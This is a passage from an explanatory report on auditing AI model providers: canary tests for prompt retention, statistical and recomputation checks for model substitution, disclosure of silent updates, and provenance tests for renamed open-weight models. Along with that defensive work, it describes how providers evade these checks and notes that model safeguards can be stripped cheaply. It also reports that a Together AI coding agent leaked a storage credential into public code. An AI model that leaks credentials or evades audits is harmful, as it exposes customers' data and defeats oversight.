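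One episode in Dragos's findings is hard to explain as the work of a purely automatic system. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a link, someone posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes people in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it on six devices. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so KBY Technologies concludes that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. A log of links would explain the post equally well, but keeping one would still be retention, because a link is part of the prompt, and anyone who has a private link to a document can often open it. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat confidential information they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

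Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns samples of prompts that customers sent in June and July, which the company had collected for testing and kept in a private store. One of its AI coding agents put a credential for that store into public code, and an intruder downloaded the samples, including five decoy credentials planted by security researchers, according to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026).

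OpenRouter, the marketplace through which many of these requests travel, dropped three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (each endpoint is a provider's entry point for one model). OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that some of the removals were precautionary, so the figure is not a count of proven violations, and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December. Dragos has not named the three breached companies either, and they may or may not be the same three. OpenRouter links to security notices from Phala and Together AI, among others, but does not state whether it dropped either of them.

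Some signals are stronger than others. A login with a planted key shows that someone read the prompt and tried to exploit it. An opened link shows only that some system, perhaps a security scanner, processed the prompt. Dragos recorded that some large American providers also fetched links again after a request. A link opened weeks later is much better evidence, because the link must have been stored in the meantime.

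### How much silence proves

Suppose a breach exposes a fraction p of a provider's requests, and a tester sends n canaries. If each canary has the same independent chance of exposure, the probability of at least one signal is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the breach exposes one request in a thousand, the chance of a signal from 300 canaries falls to 26%, and at one in ten thousand it is 3%. As with the inspector's 300 random prompts at the Pentagon, getting no signal makes a rate of 1% unlikely but reveals little about lower rates.

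Even this assumes that the thief uses everything he steals. If he tries only one key in ten, a breach that exposes 1% of requests sets off about 0.1% of the canaries, and the chance of detecting it falls from 95% to 26%. A thief who recognises the bait, or who wants trade secrets rather than passwords, may never set one off.

Timing also matters, because thefts come in bursts. Suppose someone copies all of a provider's traffic for one hour in a 720-hour month. A tester who sends all 300 canaries in the same minute has a 1 in 720 chance of sending them during that hour. Spreading the same 300 canaries over the month, one every 2.4 hours, raises the chance that one falls in that hour to about 42%.

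Canaries are worst at detecting a provider that stores prompts and does nothing with them. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had a contract under which the hosting company Fireworks AI would keep none of its data. After attackers broke into Fireworks in October 2026, Notion admitted that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*). According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first reported the theft of a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Four days later it warned that customer data might be involved, and the final set included transcripts of customers' chats. Less than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected. The breach of contract came to light only because of the theft, and a canary in those chats would not have revealed it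 earlier.

OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously. This should deter providers from opening or selling prompts, since they can't tell which ones contain canaries. The tests are much less likely to deter a provider from quietly storing prompts.

### Comparing two samples of answers

A provider could also break its promises about the model to save money, by running a smaller one under the advertised name or compressing the weights more than it admits. A tester can check for this by comparing the pattern across many answers with the pattern expected from the advertised model. A single answer isn't enough, because a model usually picks each token partly at random and gives different answers to the same prompt.

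Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*, and in 2024 used it to show that 11 of 31 hosted versions of Llama differed from the weights Meta had released. Those services have changed since, but the method is still a useful baseline. It is a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source:

1. The tester sends the same prompts, several times each, to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, the reference.
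2. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same token. This count, k, measures how similar they are.
3. The tester averages k over pairs of reference answers (x, x′), pairs of provider answers (y, y′), and mixed pairs (x, y), and calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

4. The tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the statistic, many times over. If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test raises an alarm.

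Suppose a prompt must be answered "yes" or "no", and the reference model answers "yes" 70% of the time while the provider's model does so 50% of the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two provider answers agree with probability 0.5, as do one answer from each model. MMD² is then 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If both models answered "yes" equally often, it would be zero, apart from sampling error.

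With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations. The tester sets the false alarm rate, here 5%. Checking 125 endpoints serving unaltered models at that rate would produce about six false alarms on average, so a single alarm is a reason to repeat the test before accusing anyone.

A provider can make this test much less sensitive by substituting the cheaper model on only some requests. If the provider in the example does this for one request in ten, its overall rate of "yes" answers is 68%. MMD² falls to 0.0008, a hundredth of its former value, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers. Cai and colleagues examined this tactic in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), along with mild compression and special treatment for prompts that look like a test. They found that methods using only the text of answers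 did poorly at detecting subtle substitutions.

Some providers also return the probabilities the model gave to its candidate tokens, which contain far more information than the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues (2026) repeatedly request a single token and compare the average probabilities over time. This method could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. For services that return only text, they have also proposed using prompts for which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities, since a tiny change in the weights can alter which one the model usually returns. Both methods are cheap enough to run every day, but they compare a provider's outputs only with its own earlier ones, so they would miss a provider that had served the wrong model from the start.

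### Why honest machines disagree

Many honest providers would fail a test that switched off the random choice, so that the model always picked its most likely token, and then required their answers to match the reference exactly.

Computers store the numbers in a model with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction first and adding 1 afterwards gives 1. Different chips add in different orders, and one chip may change its order depending on how many users' requests it is processing together. This usually changes a model's final scores only slightly, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text.

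Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). With the random choice switched off, he sent the same prompt to one model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. When he fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly, with one test job taking 42 seconds instead of 26. Providers that compete on price have little reason to accept the slowdown, and fixing the order would not make chips from different manufacturers produce the same answers. A practical check therefore has to allow for small differences while still detecting large ones.

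### Recomputing part of an answer

A tester who has the model's weights can use a much stronger check than comparing samples. The tester takes one answer from the provider, runs the reference model on the same text, and sees whether that model could have produced it. This takes less computing time than writing the answer did, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass.

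TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025) requires the provider to send a small fingerprint with each answer, at 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The fingerprint encodes the largest values in the model's last internal layer. The tester recomputes those values and accepts the answer if they are close enough to the ones in the fingerprint. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, even when the provider and the tester used different chips. This result covers only the models and changes they tried.

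DiFR, also from 2025, can work with the text alone, provided that both sides agree on the random numbers. The provider generates them from a seed, a starting number that the tester knows. At each step the model gives every candidate token a score, the program adds that token's random number, and the highest total wins. As an invented example, suppose the tester's reference model produces these totals:

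| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 2.10 | 0.30 | 2.40 |
| mild | 1.40 | 0.95 | 2.35 |
| cold | −2.00 | 0.10 | −1.90 |

An honest provider should return "warm". If it returns "mild", the gap is only 0.05, which rounding could explain, but if it returns "cold", the gap is 4.3, which rounding almost certainly can't explain. The tester averages these gaps over the whole answer and compares the result with averages from machines known to run the model as promised. A heavily compressed model produces too many small gaps, which raises the average even if no single token looks wrong.

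DiFR distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest sample looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A second version, which adds a fingerprint of the model's internal values as TOPLOC does, reached the same AUC with two tokens. Its fingerprints took 25 to 75% less data than earlier ones. The false alarm rate, which is separate from AUC, depends on the threshold the tester chooses, and someone who checks millions of answers needs a very strict one.

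Recomputation is also better at catching a provider that cheats occasionally, because it checks each answer separately. If one answer in ten comes from a cheaper model and the check reliably recognises such answers, testing 30 randomly chosen answers gives a 96% chance of catching at least one. The tester can use ordinary traffic, so there are no special test prompts for the provider to detect.

The main limitation is that the tester needs the weights. Anyone can get them for an open-weight model, but only the developer or an auditor it trusts can run the check on a closed one. The developer in the imaginary licence could use it to confirm that the company was serving M. An ordinary customer of a closed model has to rely on statistical tests, or on TEE attestation and cryptographic proofs where the provider offers them. The tester also can't tell from a failed check which model the provider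 used instead. Identifying that model is closer to the problem of tracing a model's ancestry.

### Updates that nobody announces

All these tests assume that the provider has stated clearly which model it serves, but often it hasn't. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how well nine developers that sell access to their own models disclose changes after release. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users and is made without public disclosure, such as replacing the weights, altering a filter, or altering the hidden instructions that a provider adds to each prompt.

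One rater scored each developer on 29 questions, for a maximum of 37 points. The questions included whether customers can select a fixed version, whether the developer publishes a change log, and whether its safety tests name the version tested. The rater used public documents and ordinary access to the models, and recorded a source for every score. A co-author then audited the evidence but did not rescore the developers, so another rater might have given somewhat different totals.

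The nine developers averaged 16.4 points, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest with 23, and Meta lowest with 8. All nine offer some kind of version label, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the label "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. None of the seven developers that also run a chatbot discloses exactly which version it uses.

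Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names a fixed version that customers can call. Abraham and Bucknall give Anthropic only partial credit, because some of its reported figures come from other internal versions. No developer offered a way to confirm that the model answering a customer is the one in the safety report.

Test results are harder to interpret when a company other than the developer hosts the model. Microsoft's cloud applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own service does not. Of seven hosting companies, only Together AI disclosed how far it had compressed each model. A two-sample test could therefore detect a difference caused by a filter or a level of compression that the provider never promised to avoid, so the difference alone might not show that anyone broke a promise.

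Replicate, another host, identifies each model version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall rightly treat this as proof that fixed versions are practical. The hash is still only Replicate's own claim about which version it is running, but that claim is precise enough to test, which is most of what the statistical methods require.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that regulators replace vague duties to report "material" changes with three triggers. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Developers would also have to log and disclose any change to a filter, hidden instruction or similar component within a set time. This third trigger is the most useful for a restriction such as "filter F switched on", because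 it applies even if no outside test detects the change. Developers could, however, learn to keep a model's answers to the fixed prompts stable while its other behaviour drifts.

### Contracts that restrict testing

Testers also face a legal obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that can restrict benchmarking, the systematic measurement of a model's performance. Only Cohere's terms forbid it outright. The other five developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, prohibit using their services to build competing products, a ban they could interpret broadly enough to cover some tests.

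Competitors, at least, do face this risk. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Hosts can have similar terms, as Together AI does. It discloses more than other hosts about compression, but forbids "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

Developers have some good reasons for such clauses. A rival can use millions of answers to train a copy of a model, and from outside, that can look much like a large test. A clause could still allow a few hundred prompts to check which version is running, by limiting volume and forbidding training on the answers.

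Abraham and Bucknall suggest a safe harbour, a legal rule protecting people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. But if testers had to give notice in advance, a dishonest provider could serve the right model until the test was over. A ban on commercial purposes might also exclude Dragos, which sells security products, even though its test exposed problems that academic researchers had not. It would be better to judge testers by how they use the answers than by who pays them.

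A provider can stop a test by closing the tester's account, so testers need more than protection from lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should promise not to sue researchers acting in good faith or close their accounts. A regulator could require this promise from developers that sell to the government, or it could buy access through ordinary accounts and run the tests itself.

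### Software that provably keeps nothing

A canary test can't show that a provider stores nothing, so some researchers are trying to prove from the software that nothing is stored. TEE attestation can identify the program that handles a prompt, but an approved program might still write the prompt to a log. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) cites Phala's report of a November attack in which an intruder could read requests even though the TEE hardware worked as designed. Kang and colleagues had also audited six TEE-based AI services and found nine recurring kinds of failure, including cases where verification succeeded with the wrong model.

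Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof about a program and having a computer check every step. Unlike a test, which covers only the runs someone tries, a proof covers every run its assumptions allow. Kang and colleagues have applied formal verification to ZDR in two designs.

Verity, a service built to be verified, runs Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Its proof shows that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that the answer goes back through the encrypted channel of the customer who asked. Suppose Alice asks about her medical records and Bob then sends a request to the same machine. While generating an answer, a model keeps intermediate results in memory, and a faulty program might reuse some of Alice's for Bob. The proof means that Bob's answer must be the same whatever Alice asked before him.

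Bastion takes an existing program, llama2.c, unmodified. Kang and colleagues proved that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and can send output only through one private channel. The proof holds for any weights in the format of Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. It does not cover what the receiving program does with the output.

A customer would combine the proof with attestation, which confirms that the proven program is the one running, and would encrypt the prompt so that only that program could read it. Companies that relay the prompt would see only encrypted text. With this encryption, the sellers on the market Dragos found could not have read prompts, and MiniMax's security system would have had no links to copy.

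However, these are small models and simple programs. Commercial serving software is far larger, runs across many GPUs, and changes often. Each change may require redoing part of the proof. For now, verification looks more practical for the few parts that decrypt, log and forward prompts than for a whole commercial service.

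## Open weights: tracing an undeclared model to its source

On 19 March 2026, Cursor, which makes AI coding software, launched a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A user identified the source model within hours.

Kimi K2.5 comes with a licence, like most open-weight models, but its developer cannot supervise the people who download it, because it has no key service through which to refuse them access and no log of what they do. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models in American products together with the House's China committee, points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. To enforce its licence, a developer therefore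 first has to recognise its own model under another name.

### How Kimi came to light

The user, who goes by Fynn, routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displays outgoing requests. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, the model ID in one request included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The letters "rl" probably stand for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

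A company that took Fynn's advice would leave no such trace. The name alone was also weak proof, since anyone can call a file anything, but both companies then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi, and its vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company compared several base models and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights. Cursor trained it further on a large, mostly code dataset, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

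The licence for Kimi K2.5 permits commercial use with one unusual condition. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the model's name in its user interface, even if the product uses a derivative of the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes this condition from the licence for the model's predecessor, K2. Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its revenue was running at more than $1 billion a year, or over $80 million a month. Under the public licence alone, Cursor should have displayed the name.

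Moonshot congratulated Cursor on 20 March and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). A developer can give one customer different terms from those it offers the public, so the partnership may have waived the display requirement. VentureBeat accepts that the use was licensed but thinks Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at first. Settling that would require seeing the partnership's terms.

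Cursor named Kimi K2.5 when it announced the next version, Composer 2.5. By November, Cursor had told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*.

### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta faced a more serious breach in 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted its Llama model for military use. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They had built ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's terms banned military use and espionage, and the company called any use by the Chinese military unauthorised.

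The researchers had named Llama in their own paper, so the model's descent was not in doubt, but there was still confusion about the version. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) cites a reported military use of Llama 3.1 as a breach of its licence, but the model in the Reuters report had 13 billion weights, and Meta never released Llama 3.1 in that size. Because Meta has changed its terms between versions, a complaint has to identify the right version first.

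Meta could do little about it. The Llama licence allows Meta to end the agreement with a user who breaks it, and the user must then delete the weights. Disputes go to courts in California, whose orders a Chinese military institute can ignore. The copy also keeps working, because Llama's weights don't need a key that expires, as weights under the Weight Custody Manifest would. Meta could keep its next model from the institute only by not releasing the weights publicly.

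Within days of the report, Meta announced that American government agencies and defence contractors could use Llama for national security. The terms now allowed one country's military to use the model but not another's, although both could run the same file.

### Comparing outputs

Suppose the developer in the imaginary licence has published M, and a company sells access to a model called N. The developer suspects that N is M with some extra training, but it can only send N prompts and read the answers. Nikolić and colleagues designed a test for this situation. Tests of whether a provider serves the stated model have to pick up small differences, whereas this one has to find a resemblance that remains after someone has deliberately changed the model:

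1. The tester picks T short random prompts that could continue in many ways. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model would answer "be".
2. The tester sends each prompt to M and N and records the first token, with random choice switched off. If the service doesn't allow that, the tester repeats each prompt and takes the most common answer.
3. The tester calculates the share of prompts on which the two models agree. Writing M(xⱼ) for M's answer to prompt j, and counting 1 for a match and 0 otherwise:

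μ = (1/T) × Σ 1[M(xⱼ) = N(xⱼ)]

4. The tester repeats the comparison between N and several control models, which are similar in kind to M but unrelated to N.
5. The tester concludes that N descends from M only if N agrees with M significantly more often than with every control.

The controls are necessary because no fixed level of agreement proves descent. Two unrelated models can often give the same answer, and a real descendant may have changed a lot.

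Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Of the pairs it flagged, 90 to 95% really were parent and descendant (its precision), and it found 80 to 90% of the real pairs (its recall). The largest of these models had 4 billion weights, about 1/260 as many as Kimi K2.5, so the figures may not hold for the models that people now argue about.

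Precision also depends on how many of the suspects are guilty. When violations are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than correct detections, as with the classifiers for military prompts. The test is therefore better suited to checking a suspicion that has some other basis, such as a leaked name, than to searching for violations.

### A suspect that agrees 62% of the time

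Suppose the developer sends 1,000 prompts. N agrees with M on 62% of them and with the closest control on 50%. If the two percentages came from independent samples, the average rate would be 56%, and the usual test for a difference between two proportions would give

z = (0.62 − 0.50) / √(0.56 × 0.44 × 2/1000) ≈ 5.4

If N were no closer to M than to the control, a gap this large in M's favour would appear by chance about once in 30 million tries.

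The samples aren't independent, because the developer used the same prompts for both. A better calculation leaves out the prompts on which N agreed with both models or with neither. Suppose N agreed with both on 450 prompts. It then agreed only with M on 170 and only with the control on 50, so z is (170 − 50) / √(170 + 50), or about 8.1. A smaller overlap could lower z to about 4, but models tend to agree on the same easy prompts, so the calculation that assumed independence probably understates the evidence.

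Luck is now an unlikely explanation, but there are others. For example, M and N may both be coding models, while all the controls are general assistants. The developer adds an unrelated coding model as a control, and N agrees with it 61% of the time. The gap shrinks to one percentage point and z falls to about 0.5, which is no evidence that M and N are related. The first result showed only that both were good at code.

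A bad control can also hide a real descendant. If one of the "unrelated" models is secretly a copy of M with extra training, N will agree with it nearly as often as with M, and the tester will wrongly conclude that N doesn't descend from M. Choosing good controls requires knowing their ancestry, which is hard when companies leave it out of their announcements.

Shared training data is harder to deal with. M and N may have picked up the same habits from the same websites, or from answers by the same third model, without either descending from the other. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce false positives. Sending more prompts does not help, because a larger sample makes it more certain that a difference exists but does not show what caused it. With 100,000 prompts, even the one-point gap gives a z of about 4.6.

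### What the resemblance survives

The test works because light further training usually leaves most of a model's behavior unchanged. Nikolić and colleagues expect it to miss models that were heavily trained further on large and varied data. Composer 2 might be one of these, since three quarters of the computation used to train it came after Kimi's own training.

Quantization, the kind of compression that stores each weight with fewer bits, should do much less damage. The Sable prover uses a whole-number version of a model, which agreed with the original on 86.3% of next tokens. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 62% in the example, because Nikolić and colleagues choose prompts on which agreement is difficult. But it suggests that rounding alone rarely prevents a model from being traced to its parent.

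Merging, or averaging the weights of several models, probably dilutes the resemblance to each of them. Distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers, may leave a strong resemblance because the new model learns to answer as the old one did. The tester then can't tell whether the company copied weights or only collected answers, a difference that matters under many licences.

A newer method, *Stemma* (2026), also needs only text from the suspect. To build a fingerprint, the tester needs the scores that the source model gives its candidate tokens, which the developer of M can easily read. Two models count as related if one derives from the other or if they are the same model in different set-ups. *Stemma* assumes that nobody has altered the suspect or its interface to recognise and dodge the test queries. Nikolić and colleagues also leave deliberate evasion aside. A company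 that conceals a model's origin has a motive to evade these tests, so a negative result should carry little weight if the company is determined to do so.

### Comparing weights

If N's weights are public too, the developer can use a test in which shared training data cannot produce a false match. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, which checks whether two models began from separate random weights. It relies on the hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer.

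Swapping hidden unit 3 with hidden unit 500, along with their connections, doesn't change a model's answers. Ordinary training also treats every position alike, so two models that started separately would have similar units in the same positions only by chance. But if N began as a copy of M, unit 500 in N is still a slightly altered version of unit 500 in M, however much training followed.

Take a layer with three units, each with two weights:

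| Unit | Weights in M | Weights in N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2.1, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (0.1, 2.9) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (0.9, −1.1) |

The squared differences between M and N add up to 0.06. M's three units can be arranged in five other orders, which give totals between 4.86 and 33.66. The original order fits best by a wide margin, but with only six possible orders, it would fit best by chance one time in six. A layer in a real model has thousands of units, so the original order would almost never fit best by chance.

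The full procedure is a permutation test. The tester measures how similar M and N are, shuffles M's hidden units T times, and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. Leaving aside the treatment of ties,

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar to N as M is) / (T + 1)

If M and N are independent, M is just one more random ordering, and a p-value of 0.01 or less turns up in about 1% of cases. With 999 shuffles the lowest possible value is 0.001. To get lower values without endless shuffling, Zhu and colleagues match each unit in M with the most similar unit in N and check whether the matches are in the same positions. They calculate a rank correlation,

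r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between a unit and its match. In the table every unit matches its own counterpart, so r is 1. For unrelated models it is close to 0. Zhu and colleagues then convert r into a p-value with a standard formula.

The p-value is exact whatever data either model learned from, and it requires no assumptions about how the suspect model N was trained. The tester needs to know only that M's training treated the hidden units alike, which M's developer is in a good position to know. The test needs no control models. I find this evidence far more convincing than any level of agreement between outputs.

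Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2, which form 210 pairs. The models shared an origin in 69 pairs, and the test gave extremely small p-values for all 69. One of the models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, came from Llama 2. Mistral's chief executive had already admitted this in 2024 and described the leaked file as quantized, so the result is some evidence that the method also works on quantized models.

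Composer 2 would be a harder test than Llemma, because Cursor used about three times as much computation on it as had gone into the base model. However, much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at tasks, which doesn't change the weights, so Composer 2's weights may differ less from the base model's than that ratio suggests.

The exact p-value requires both models to have the same architecture, and it fails if someone deliberately rearranges N to hide its origin. For such cases, Zhu and colleagues have a second test, which matches up corresponding units in the two models and then compares them. Its results were near zero for every related pair they tried, even after they had retrained whole layers from scratch. For 141 unrelated pairs, the results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. However, this test has no mathematical guarantee.

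The second test can also examine a model piece by piece. It identified the layers that Meta took from Llama 3.1-8B to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 models, and the layers that StripedHyena-7B shares with Mistral-7B. This should help trace models assembled from parts of several others.

Neither test detects distillation. A distilled model starts from its own random weights, so it is independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition, even if it learned everything from another model's answers.

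### Fingerprints planted before release

A developer can mark M before publishing it by training it to give unusual answers to a set of secret prompts. Later, the developer sends those prompts to N and checks whether it gives the same answers. Like the output comparison, this method needs only text access to N, but it does not work for models already released without a mark.

A match can be very strong evidence. Suppose an unrelated model would give each planted answer by chance one time in a thousand. If N gives seven of ten planted answers, the probability that an unrelated model would give at least that many is about 10⁻¹⁹. But the developer has to prove that it chose the prompts in advance. Otherwise it could question N first, note some odd answers, and present them as its own fingerprint. Publishing a hash of the secret list before releasing M would rule this out.

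Xu and colleagues tested the idea on 11 models in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) and found that the fingerprints survived further training without affecting the models' normal behaviour. A developer needs many secret prompts, because each one stops being useful once it has been revealed in a dispute. Nasery and colleagues reported in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) that they had put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B without making it less useful, and that the fingerprints persisted after ordinary further training.

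Merging doesn't necessarily remove such marks either. Cong and colleagues found in *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024) that planted prompts of the kind Xu and colleagues use survived merging, but a watermark hidden in a model's quantized weights did not. Quantization should rarely change an answer the developer has firmly trained into the model.

These results concern people who weren't trying to remove the fingerprints. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, also from 2025, researchers acted as a dishonest host and bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Planted fingerprints are therefore likely to catch a company that never thought about them, which may be most companies, but a developer shouldn't expect them to catch a company that has.

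### When the copy contains only answers

In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3 (Digital Journal, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

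Provenance tests are weakest for an accusation of distillation like this one. Anthropic could privately compare Kimi K3's public weights with its own, but a distilled model would pass as independent. Similar answers would prove little, because text written by Claude is common online and any developer may have trained on it. Planted prompts also fail, because whoever collects the answers would have to happen to ask the secret questions.

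A hosted service could instead put a faint statistical pattern into all its answers. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that a model trained on such text picks up traces of the pattern, which could be detected with a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the training text carried it. This works for a model behind a service, but whoever runs an open-weights model controls how it picks its words and can leave the pattern out.

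The developer's account records are probably the most useful evidence. They may reveal thousands of linked accounts sending systematic questions, and perhaps who paid for them. But they only show that someone collected the answers, and the developer still has to connect those answers to a particular model.

### From descent to a breach

A tiny p-value in the weight test shows that M and N share an origin, but not which came first. N may descend from M, M from N, or both from an older model. Release dates usually settle this, and a dated public hash of M's weights would help. The company may have got N from someone who had altered and renamed M, and may not know where it came from. A signed record of N's lineage would show this directly, if the people involved had kept one.

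Even then the developer has established only that the licence applies. How it can check whether the company has broken the licence depends on the term. For an attribution clause like Kimi's, the developer can look for the attribution on the product's screen, though it may need the company's accounts to know whether revenue has passed the clause's threshold. A term that requires filter F is almost impossible to enforce for open weights, because F is a separate program and the model runs without it. Refusals trained into the model can also be removed. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese developer Zhipu at a few thousand dollars of computing.

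Provenance tests can't show who is using a model, or whether it is being used for surveillance or military purposes, because a model is the same whoever uses it. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone could have downloaded that model. Evidence of forbidden use has to come from publications, leaks, purchasing documents or the damage itself, as it did with ChatBIT.

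### What a developer can do with a finding

The easiest step is to ask the company, in public if necessary. Cursor, which had customers and a reputation to protect, admitted the connection within hours. Nikolić and colleagues warn that a false accusation harms both sides, so a developer should be fairly sure of its evidence before asking.

If the company denies everything and keeps N's weights secret, the developer could use the output test to justify a lawsuit and then ask the court to order a comparison of the weights. The company would object that this exposes its trade secrets. The two sides could run the comparison inside a TEE, as in an attestable audit, and release only the p-value.

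It is doubtful whether copyright protects weights, because a computer produced the numbers. If it doesn't, the licence may bind people only as a contract, and someone who got M from a third party could argue that they never agreed to it. Even a developer that wins a lawsuit will find it easier to collect damages or stop a product than to make sure every copy is deleted.

Moonshot has since moved towards terms that are easier to enforce. Its licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, requires any company that sells access to AI models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over twelve months. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was asking the three cloud companies for up to 30% of their revenue from services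 based on K3. The talks were at an early stage.

This approach depends much less on detection. Hosts advertise the models they offer, and OpenRouter listed seven providers for K3 on the day Willison wrote about its release. The large hosts have money and lawyers who read licences. K3's weights also take up 1.56 terabytes, so most customers will rent access rather than run the model themselves. A developer could use the same agreements to impose other terms, such as requiring hosts to keep filter F on or refuse certain customers. It could check compliance with some of these terms using the tests for hosted models.

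Agreements with hosts would not have stopped ChatBIT, however, because a military institute with its own computers needs no host. It also sells nothing and can ignore a foreign court. A developer that finds such use unacceptable has to act before release, by withholding the weights or sharing them only under a custody scheme.

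## US federal purchasing: declarations of origin and signed model records

The US government now wants to keep certain AI models out of the products it buys. Any product might contain one, so the government has no particular suspect, whereas a developer looking for its own model under another name usually does. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for the whole federal government, requires clause 552.239-7001 in new contracts for AI built on large language models. The clause covers where a model comes from, who controls it and what suppliers may do with the government's data. To learn whether suppliers comply, GSA mostly has to rely on what they declare.

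### The March draft

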